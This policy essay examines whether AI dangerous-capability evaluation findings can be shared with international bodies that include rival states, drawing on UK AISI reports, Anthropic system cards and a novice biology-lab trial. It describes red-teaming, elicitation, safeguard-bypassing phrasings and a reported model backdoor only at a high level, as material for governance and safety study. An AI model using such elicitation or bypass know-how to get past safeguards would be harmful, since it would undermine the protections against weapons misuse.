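# Whether universal membership rules out sharing dangerous-capability findings in international AI bodies

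## What a dangerous-capability finding contains and who would receive it

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can give substantial help with weapons, cyberattacks or comparable harm. The companies that develop the most advanced models run these tests, often before releasing a model, and so do the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. A dangerous-capability finding is the result of such a test, for instance that beginners plan a laboratory procedure far better with a model than without it. These findings matter to countries that build no advanced models, and some of the international bodies that now deal with AI are open to every state. One argument is that a body with rival states among its members (states that another member treats as military or strategic adversaries) can never receive such findings, because anything shared with the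 body would also reach the adversary.

A test for dangerous capabilities produces several kinds of material, from a one-line verdict to the full transcript of a model explaining something it should not explain. One rule may not suit all of them, but the argument as stated treats a finding as a single object that its owner either shares or keeps.

### How developers and institutes test a model

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, describes most of the methods in use. It draws on two years of tests on models released up to October 2025.

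The simplest method is to give the model an exam and compare its score with that of human experts. UK AISI has private question sets in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. Its human experts, most of whom have doctorates, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms. Standard question sets like these are called benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the model cards in which developers report their tests. Its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that benchmarks make up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some benchmarks are public, while others are private because their questions are too close to real biological threats. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026),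 Meta separates public evaluations from private ones built around harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them.

In other tests, the model has to complete a task. UK AISI has models write step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures and scores them out of ten. Instructions that score below five lack an essential component and could not succeed. UK AISI then tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the scoring. The usual cyber test is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak system to reach a hidden piece of text. A harder test uses a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must carry out a long attack in stages. On one such range, the models of 2025 seldom got past the easiest of the early stages, but UK AISI later found significant improvement on multi-step attacks when it tested Claude Mythos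 Preview, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic.

Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons is especially hard because much of the knowledge needed to grade its answers is secret. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Starting in April 2024, NNSA specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to get dangerous information out of it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

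All of these tests measure the model. They don't show whether a person with bad intentions would get any further by using it. Uplift is the difference between how well people do at a harmful task with the model and how well they do without it. Testers measure it with something like a medical trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute found no such trial at the other six developers it compared. UK AISI has also run a study of this type, on non-experts writing laboratory protocols. It reports that the odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times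 as high with a model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Every score so far depends on how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's ability, a process specialists call elicitation. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model, without changing the model itself, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. So a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not try very hard to get it to.

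### One finding in four layers

An invented example that involves no weapon shows what a test produces. A guild of stage magicians guards the secret of an illusion, the Glass Cabinet, and fears that an AI model named Lantern will let any beginner perform it. The guild recruits 60 beginners and gives them two days to prepare. All of them may use the internet, and half may also use Lantern with its refusals switched off. Three magicians who do not know which beginners had Lantern then judge who has performed the illusion successfully. Before the test, the guild decided to count Lantern as dangerous if it at least doubles the share of beginners who succeed.

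The top layer is the headline judgement, in this case that Lantern has crossed the guild's threshold. Someone who trusts the guild learns from this that there is a reason to act, but not how large the effect is or how the guild reached its judgement. Real headline judgements are about as short. In June 2026, Anthropic judged the chemical and biological uplift from its model Claude Sonnet 5 to be "limited" for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. A headline may also be a comparison, as when Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

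How informative the judgement is depends on the threshold behind it. If the guild's threshold had been that Lantern can replace a professional magician, the same results from the 60 beginners might have led to the opposite judgement. A real threshold has changed in a similar way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift but do not meet the new wording. A foreign ministry told only "not crossed" would need to know which wording was in force.

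The aggregate result comes next. It gives scores, success rates or measured gains without the tasks that produced them. In the magicians' case, 18 of the 30 beginners with Lantern succeeded, against 6 of the 30 without it. This shows the reader the size of the effect, which can be correctly described in two ways. The success rate tripled, from 20% to 60%. The odds, which are successes divided by failures, rose sixfold, from 0.25 (6/24) to 1.5 (18/12). UK AISI's 4.7 is a ratio of odds, so the share of people who succeeded must have risen by a smaller factor. The magicians' estimate is also very uncertain because only 60 people took part. The usual 95% interval around the sixfold figure runs from about 2 to about 19.

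The third layer is the method description, which explains how the guild designed and ran the test without giving away the secret itself. It covers how the guild found its beginners, how long they had, what the judges knew, which version of Lantern they used and whether its refusals were on. It might include a specimen question with the telling words blacked out. A reader can use this description to look for mistakes. If the half with Lantern happened to include a dozen keen amateur conjurors, the sixfold figure would mean very little, and neither the headline nor the aggregate result would reveal the problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark ought to contain, including the number of questions, the grading process, the elicitation and the human comparison. Its example of a specimen question blacks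 out the organism and the steps of the answer but keeps the form of the task and its difficulty ranking. It appears that much of what an outsider needs can be written down without the dangerous part.

The remaining layer is hazardous detail. For the guild, this means the questions and their answers, the transcripts in which Lantern explains the Glass Cabinet, and the exact wording that bypasses the public version's refusals. Anyone who reads this layer can perform the illusion. In a real test, the equivalents are test answers, transcripts, techniques for drawing out the capability, and unpatched software flaws.

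The line between the last two layers, method description and hazardous detail, is unclear for elicitation techniques, which testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Both reviewers and criminals would want to know these techniques. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, reports that many experts would publish them but that the group could not agree to do so. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the effort involved, such as the number of hours, or general principles, such as the use of tools. Under the definitions used here, the number of hours belongs in the method description, while the working technique is hazardous detail.

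Even the top layer can sometimes be harmful. The Forum's brief generally advises developers to publish high-level findings, but not one that would confirm a specific new biological threat. It also notes that once a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful material private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. It adds that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a capability. Outsiders may therefore get the least detail when a finding is most alarming.

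### Who might receive it, and what for

When UK AISI published its first report on trends, it explained that for roughly its first two years it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme centres on a similar group of recipients. Its three tiers are for the public, for trusted networks (government agencies, researchers and other developers), and for those directly responsible for guarding against the risk. No international body appears in any of them.

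International recipients differ mainly in who their members are:

- Universal bodies are open to any state or report to all of them, like the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025.
- Some bodies have a limited membership that still includes rivals. The G20's Financial Stability Board joins finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the large economies, including the United States, China and Russia.
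- The UN Security Council, also limited, has fifteen members, and the same three countries hold permanent seats in it beside Britain and France.
- Clubs choose whom to admit, as the network of national AI safety institutes does.
- Two-state channels have no third party in the room. The two may be allies, or adversaries such as the United States and China.

Membership in an international body does not by itself determine who receives a finding. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards with their network partners by default and decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. She would not share results from unreleased models with the whole network, but might pass them to particular allies. She worries that each additional recipient makes leaks more likely, and that companies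 might stop cooperating with an institute that shared their information.

Some international work is done without receiving findings first-hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which 100 experts wrote with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, synthesizes existing literature. Such a synthesis can include a test result only after someone has written it up.

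Recipients also want findings for different reasons. A health ministry or a UN panel may want to judge how serious a risk is so that it can decide whether to prepare. The headline judgement and the aggregate result would seem to give it most of what it needs. UK AISI publishes its report on trends to build a shared understanding among governments, industry and the public. The report gives aggregated results but withholds the details of high-risk tasks.

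Checking whether someone else's judgement is sound is more demanding. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that the model does not reach the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But the reviewers could not be certain whether one of the automated tests had given the model a fair chance to show what it could do, and they objected that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. In a case outside the weapons field, Anthropic gave non-public material to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, so that it could review the company's claim that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the company's report does not adequately support its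 conclusion. The two reviews addressed different questions, so they cannot prove that access explains the different verdicts, but they do suggest why a checker would ask for the method description and sometimes for more.

There are two ways to meet that demand. One is to give more detail to more reviewers, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) argues for because the science is young and testers often work in a hurry. The other is to have one trusted party review the details on behalf of the others. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if an independent body, such as a safety institute, has seen them and the report includes that body's statement.

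The remaining purpose, repairing a specific weakness, probably requires sharing hazardous details in some cases but not all. If UK AISI finds a phrasing that gets a model past its safeguards, the developer presumably needs that phrasing, or something near it, to block it. In the nuclear tests, however, Anthropic built a safeguard without receiving the government's secrets. *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published by Anthropic, recounts that after a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that company staff could see, and Anthropic used it to build an automatic filter. In a first trial on hundreds of invented prompts, the filter flagged 94.8% of the weapons queries and none of the harmless ones.

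So the three purposes may well require different layers, with judgement needing the least and repair often needing the most. This is a conjecture about what recipients need, testable only against the record of actual disclosures.

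## The argument against sharing with bodies that include rival states

A health ministry and an outside reviewer may need quite different parts of a finding, but the case against universal bodies makes no allowance for this. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Whatever an international body receives reaches all of its members.
2. A universal body has members that are rivals of the country that holds the finding.
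3. A dangerous-capability finding would help a rival, either by teaching it how to build or use the capability or by showing it what the holder's systems can do.
4. A responsible holder does not give a rival such help, because the harm outweighs whatever good the sharing might do.

The conclusion is that no responsible holder, whether a company or a government, will ever give such a finding to a universal body.

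The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 2 is true of the UN, since the United States, China and Russia are all members. The other three are open to dispute, and premise 3 matters most. Because the conclusion contains the word "ever", premise 3 has to be true of all four layers of a finding, from the headline judgement down to hazardous detail. If it is true only of hazardous detail, the argument shows only that the full membership of a universal body should not receive such detail, which hardly anyone would deny.

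### Who holds this view

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, make a similar argument about a much smaller body. The network, which was about to hold its first meeting, included nine countries and the European Union but not China. They suggest that methods for testing national-security risks might have to stay among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence, because such tests often involve classified information. If ten friendly members are too many for this material, a body of 193 that includes rivals is too many as well. But they also want the institutes to share some test results across the network, so they accept premises 3 and 4 only for some kinds of material.

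The American government has taken positions toward one rival, China, that match premise 4 of the argument. Before the first official US–China talks on AI, in May 2024, a senior official told reporters that the talks would not promote technical collaboration of any kind and that American policies for protecting technology were "not up for negotiation" (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

The United States objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI for a different reason. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American delegate appealed to sovereignty and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Newsday quotes an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, as refusing to cede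 authority to international bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She was worried about rivals inside a universal body, but about their influence over the rules rather than their access to test results.

### What a rival could gain

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two harms that premise 3 conflates. They wrote about "track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries, here mainly the United States and China. The distinction applies equally to official bodies.

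One harm cited in this argument is proliferation, the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This method makes a model easier to steer, which makes it both safer and more useful, including to an army. A rival that learns the method gets both benefits. It might then build weapons with the resulting systems or compete better economically. The race between developers might also tighten, tempting them to cut corners on safety, and there would be one more actor able to cause a catastrophe through carelessness.

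The other harm is capability disclosure, where a rival learns what a country's systems can do without learning how to copy them. Someone at a meeting may reveal this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while discussing where a company is investing. Guest and Williams describe several ways a rival could exploit the knowledge. If it learns that a country has excellent AI-based cyber defences, it can put more money into attack or compete in another field. If it learns of a weakness, such as unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, it can target it. A rival that is more certain about a country's military strength may also act more boldly. Whether disclosure also speeds up the race is unclear. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which it makes the race more dangerous and another in which it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

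Capability disclosure can occur without proliferation. In the stage magicians' guild example, suppose a competing guild hears only that the model Lantern has crossed the danger threshold. It still cannot perform the Glass Cabinet, so the secret has not spread, but it now knows that such a model exists. Proliferation is mainly a risk of sharing hazardous detail, whereas a headline judgement about one's own model discloses a capability almost by definition. Removing the dangerous parts of a finding therefore protects the holder against proliferation but not against capability disclosure.

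The separation is imperfect, since knowing that something works is itself a clue. Thurnherr points out that leaked evaluation results could steer a competitor towards research it would not otherwise have considered promising. She also worries that an estimate of how badly someone could misuse a model might give a malicious actor a reason to steal the model.

Capability disclosure is thus the best support for premise 3 at the upper layers, but it is weaker than it appears. Guest and Williams count disclosure as a harm when it happens against a government's wishes. They note that governments sometimes reveal strategic capabilities on purpose, for instance under arms control agreements, and that this has sometimes made relations more stable. A holder that decides to report a headline judgement also discloses it deliberately and can weigh the possible harm beforehand. Developers also publish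 many headline judgements themselves, and sharing those with an international body reveals nothing new to rivals.

That leaves unpublished findings, especially those about unreleased models. Thurnherr would keep these from the wider network of institutes. But once the developer releases the model, she moves the same results to a middle category, where the institutes decide case by case whether to share them, depending partly on the level of detail. So premise 3 may stop being true of a result after the model's release.

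### Why evaluations are harder to share than other safety work

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine what rivals risk when they work together on AI safety. They name four dangers:

- The joint work may advance the most powerful AI capabilities worldwide, including harmful ones.
- It may help a rival catch up with the leader.
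- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know that infrastructure in depth.
- It may give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and protocols than on evaluations. A verification method checks a claim already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The parties can agree in advance on what inspectors will see, as states did under the Open Skies Treaty, which let them fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some risk remains, since an inspector in a data centre may also notice how its owner protects it. Protocols are written rules and best practices. They mostly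 record what all the parties already know, so nobody needs to reveal a secret to draft one.

Evaluations uncover new information about a model, and some of the techniques they use also improve the model. In a harmless example from Bucknall and colleagues, testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built this instruction into their products. A rival that learns how to elicit better performance on a dangerous task may be able to use the technique just as directly. A numerical test of a dangerous capability also gives anyone trying to build that capability a way to measure progress. Tests of cyberattack skills may draw on sensitive knowledge, and joint testing may require access to the models themselves.

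Even so, Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate on some evaluations. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content gives away little of military value, and early experiments suggest that evaluators can run some tests without revealing the test data.

These arguments concern joint research, which involves much more than an international body receiving a written finding. Sending a document carries almost no risk of a hidden backdoor, and a success rate reported without the underlying tasks doesn't reveal how the capability was elicited. The arguments still make a good case against sharing working techniques and test material with a rival, but a much weaker one against sharing scores.

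*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. Such training needs tasks and a way to grade attempts at them, and a complete evaluation contains both. RAND therefore considers it safer for the United States to talk to China about non-technical matters, such as risk management, incident reporting and the "red lines" at which a capability should cause alarm. It adds that the United States might learn from these talks, because all three of China's AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting.

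The commentary also discusses the objection that China's researchers will eventually find most of the same things themselves. RAND grants that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress becomes much faster. This reply was easier to make in January 2025 than it is now, because the smaller the lead, the less time a rival needs to discover what the leader withholds. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Chinese models had come to the American frontier after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

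RAND cites a historical precedent that counts against premise 4. During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action link technology, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union because a safer Soviet arsenal also made Americans safer. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, so the United States could share the useful part without the dangerous part. But American officials declined to share the locks with Pakistan, fearing that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, safer AI models could lead a rival's army to rely on them sooner.

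### Leaks and direct receipt

A rival can obtain a finding because a member of the body leaks it, by accident or on purpose, or because the rival is itself a member and receives it like everyone else. These two problems have different remedies, but Adan and colleagues mention both in a single sentence warning against passing developers' most sensitive information around the network.

The danger of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each recipient has the same probability *p* of leaking a finding. The probability that one recipient keeps it secret is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all *n* of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

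1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a finding, a figure invented for this illustration, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients, the initial size of the network of safety institutes. It is about 33% with 40, the number of experts on the UN panel, and about 86% with 193, the number of UN member states.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but in practice they would often be connected. If all the recipients read the finding on the same computer system, one break-in exposes every copy. In the extreme case, where either all the recipients leak or none does, the chance of a leak stays at 1% however many there are. The result also depends heavily on how careful the recipients are. Ten careless recipients with a 5% chance each have about a 40% chance of producing at least one leak, compared with about 18% for 193 careful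 recipients with a 0.1% chance each.

If premise 1 is true and a rival is a member, the rival receives the finding directly, so the odds of a leak no longer matter. Even in a body of only two states, one of them a rival, the finding is certain to reach the rival. A body of 100 friendly states, each with a 1% chance of leaking, would still keep the secret about 37% of the time.

Better computer security and a shorter list of recipients reduce leaks, but they do not stop a rival on the list from receiving the findings. To deal with that, the holder has to change what the body receives or which members see it. Expelling one rival from a body of 193 members would hardly change the chance of a leak. The objection that findings might leak therefore applies to any large body, even one without rivals. Only the objection that a rival would receive the findings directly is specific to bodies that include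 rivals.

### The case for universal membership

The simplest reply is to deny premise 1. A body can receive a finding without passing it to every member, for instance by giving it to a restricted technical committee. Adan and colleagues propose something similar for the network of safety institutes. Core members would have full access to shared resources, associate members would see a selection, and observers would join particular working groups. They suggest that China could be an associate, or that individual Chinese scientists and institutes could take part as observers. They cite as a precedent Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, where the hosts invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings.

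But that proposal was meant for a club, which can make unequal access a condition of joining. In a universal body, the states left off the committee would already be members, and they would have to accept that others see more than they do. They would also have to agree on who sits on the committee. If a rival could insist on a seat, it would still receive the findings directly.

Tiered disclosure is instead an objection to premise 3. Every member of the body gets the same material, but the holder leaves out whatever would help a rival. Guest and Williams favour a version of this for unofficial talks. The topics they consider low-risk include lessons from running dangerous-capability evaluations, the rules that should govern such tests, and the ways an accident or misuse could lead to catastrophe. They do not try to settle how much risk would be worth taking for a more informative exchange.

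Other replies concern how premise 4 weighs harm against good. States outside a club still bear the risk because, as Adan and colleagues note, no country is immune to AI-driven cyberattacks or to chemical and biological threats, and a country that never hears of a finding cannot prepare for what it describes. The poorest countries have the fewest alternatives. In its first report, the UN panel warned that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the AI systems on which they increasingly depend, according to The Next Web (2026). The United Nations presents the panel partly as a remedy, since it is supposed to make complex assessments accessible to all member states.

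Rival states also have their own findings. Adan and colleagues point to the Shanghai AI Lab, whose SALAD-Bench tests cover the risk that a model helps with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and to a think tank in China's industry ministry that runs its own evaluations. Chinese findings can also concern American models. Xiao mentions that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned the model's internal use.

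If Chinese holders accepted the four premises, they would keep all such findings from any body that includes the United States. Each side would then know less about models that may be used against it or that its own citizens use every day. Premise 4 is much less convincing when the holder can expect something in return, although an exchange is only worthwhile if each side can trust the other's reports.

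Chinese officials have further reasons for preferring UN venues, mostly to do with fairness. Beijing mainly stresses capacity building, meaning help for other countries to develop and govern AI. AI Safety in China (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a "Group of Friends" that China and Zambia founded at the UN in 2024 for this purpose. Representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations attended its second meeting. The newsletter contrasts this work with what Beijing regards as American-led technological protectionism. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Chinese side complained of American "restrictions and pressure" at the May 2024 talks. When the General Assembly voted on the panel in 2026, China's delegate asked for capacity building to be a core issue, and Uruguay, speaking for the Group of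 77 and China, called for the fair inclusion of developing countries.

One Chinese complaint challenges premise 3 more directly. In May 2025, a Chinese government white paper opposed stretching the concept of national security too far. The same month, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, warned that some people in Britain risked doing this, which might hinder scientific cooperation. On this view, governments call information dangerous when it is merely valuable. That may well be true of some findings, but the complaint is hard to apply to working elicitation techniques or unpatched software flaws.

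China also has an interest in the programmes, which AI Safety in China describes as part of an effort to establish the country as a leader among developing nations. Still, the officials' reasons support membership, training and a say in the rules, all of which a body could provide without circulating any hazardous detail.

Not all Chinese advocates of cooperation look to the UN. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for a dialogue between the two governments. It would cover evaluation methods, expectations for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and a joint technical group would meet regularly. Xiao considers the main obstacles political rather than technical. This position contradicts premise 4 for certain kinds of information, but it does not support universal membership in particular.

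### Secrecy and export law

Sometimes the law leaves the holder of a finding no choice about whether to share it. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that safety institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models even with one another. The US government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls if disclosure could damage national security. Nuclear weapon data comes under a separate, stricter law. A company's test of its own model is not automatically secret, but it may become so if government specialists contribute classified knowledge to it.

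American export rules can cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Bucknall and colleagues describe how researchers who work with foreign partners may have to consult the Commerce Control List, which names controlled items, and check the partners against lists of sanctioned institutions. The rules generally do not apply to information that is already public. They can also allow cooperation with a rival. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Biden administration expanded the controls on advanced chips four times but also created exemptions so that American companies could develop technical standards with Chinese ones.

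China has comparable barriers. Its state secrets law forbids the unauthorised transfer of secrets abroad, and its 2021 Data Security Law restricts the export of what the authorities consider "important data". A separate rule requires companies to report software flaws to the government. Whether a Chinese laboratory could send a dangerous-capability finding to an international body would presumably depend on how officials classified it.

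For material that these laws cover, premise 4 doesn't depend on weighing harm against good, because the holder may not share the material without permission. But the laws mostly restrict particular kinds of information, and they also apply to sharing with a friendly club. Governments can also grant permission or produce a version with the secrets removed, as American nuclear officials did when they wrote Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff could lawfully read.

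## Biological and chemical results published in aggregate

Institutes and companies have already shared some dangerous-capability findings with every state by publishing them. They mostly publish aggregate results and withhold the hazardous detail. This is the simplest form of tiered disclosure, in which every country gets the same results. It works if those results are useful to governments but of little help to a weapons programme.

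### What UK AISI published

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025, shows when models overtook experts and by how much. On the institute's biology questions, models scored about 40% lower than experts in relative terms in 2022. They passed the experts at the start of 2024, and their lead has grown since. Late in 2024, models began to write laboratory instructions that graders judged feasible.

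The institute also tested how well models could troubleshoot failed experiments. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher, which would put them a little above 80%. Some questions came with photographs like those a confused beginner might take. On these, the models gave far worse advice than a doctoral student until mid-2025, when they beat the experts for the first time. The institute also reported that in one genetic design task, models could find the pieces they needed but struggled to complete the design from start to finish.

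UK AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks, so the three tasks with photographs appear without names, alongside expert scores of 42%, 48% and 64%. Readers can see that the tasks differ in difficulty but not what they involve.

The report also leaves out some harmless numbers. It gives an odds ratio of 4.7 for novices who wrote laboratory protocols with a model, compared with an internet-only group, but doesn't give either group's success rate. If 5% of the internet-only group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply about 20% with a model, but if 50% had, it would imply about 82%. These are very different situations for anyone planning a response, and publishing the two percentages would have shown which was closer to the truth. The omission is odd because the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as an accessible summary designed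 to cut through hype.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. The 2026 cards give headline judgements on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them.

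Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. A company may treat a model as past a threshold because tests showed that it is, or because they failed to rule it out, and the classification alone does not show which.

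Claude Mythos 5 received the same two verdicts as Opus 5, but Anthropic called the one on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A foreign ministry that received only the verdicts would see no difference between the two models, but adding one sentence would correct that without disclosing anything hazardous.

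Verdicts on CB-2 are also hard to compare over time because Anthropic has reworded that threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, notes that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. To judge that, outsiders would need to know whether any model would have failed under one wording and passed under the other.

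These cards pose a problem for the argument against universal bodies, because Anthropic has published headline judgements for one model after another. The company probably publishes only what it considers safe, but a defender who makes this point concedes that some findings are safe to share, which the argument denied. However, published results reveal little about the findings that holders have kept private.

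### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Neither UK AISI's scores nor Anthropic's verdicts make clear how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

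The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous answers. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

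The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose before the trial began, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But with only nine successes in all, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

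The researchers planned the trial expecting many more people to finish, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So it is weak evidence that AI gives no help, though it counts against the very large effect the researchers had planned for.

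Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in the participants' skill. They estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. This post hoc analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers added it after finding that few people had finished. Even so, an effect above 2.6 looks unlikely for these tasks and these models.

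Other results point towards a modest benefit from AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who completes one step is more likely to reach the next. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

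UK AISI reports from its internal studies that novices who consulted the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in cell culture, the only task in their trial with enough successes to analyse in this way. The findings seem to conflict on this point, but readers can't be sure because UK AISI gives no figures for its claim.

An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The study's design made that decision easier. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and chose tasks that did not connect into a single usable procedure, so they could publish their methods and analysis code along with the results. The finding was also fairly reassuring, and the board might have been more reluctant if 40% of the AI group had finished.

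### What a government can conclude without seeing a protocol

Imagine a health ministry in a country that builds no advanced models and has only these documents. It can draw several conclusions.

A ministry should not treat models' exam scores as estimates of danger. By mid-2025, models were beating specialists on written questions, yet more than nine in ten novices in the trial failed with or without AI. If a ministry wants to know how much a new model helps beginners, it should ask for a physical trial or help pay for one.

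It can also infer that practical skill was still a serious barrier in 2025, even for people given a laboratory and materials. Controls on who can use laboratories and order biological supplies therefore seem worth keeping, although the trial did not test them directly, since its participants never had to obtain anything. The trial also did not test trained attackers, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

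The reassurance is also temporary. UK AISI cites outside estimates that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap has held, models as good as those in the trial were free to download by about April 2026, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from such models. UK AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". A ministry can plan around a buffer of several months without knowing anything about the underlying tasks.

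The documents also differ on how much models help. Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit for novices in 2025, while Anthropic treats its 2026 models as able to significantly help people with basic training. This may be because the newer models are better, because Anthropic is being cautious, or because it relies on tests that involve no laboratory work. The ministry cannot tell which from the published material, but repeating the trial with current models would be more useful to it than another set of exam scores.

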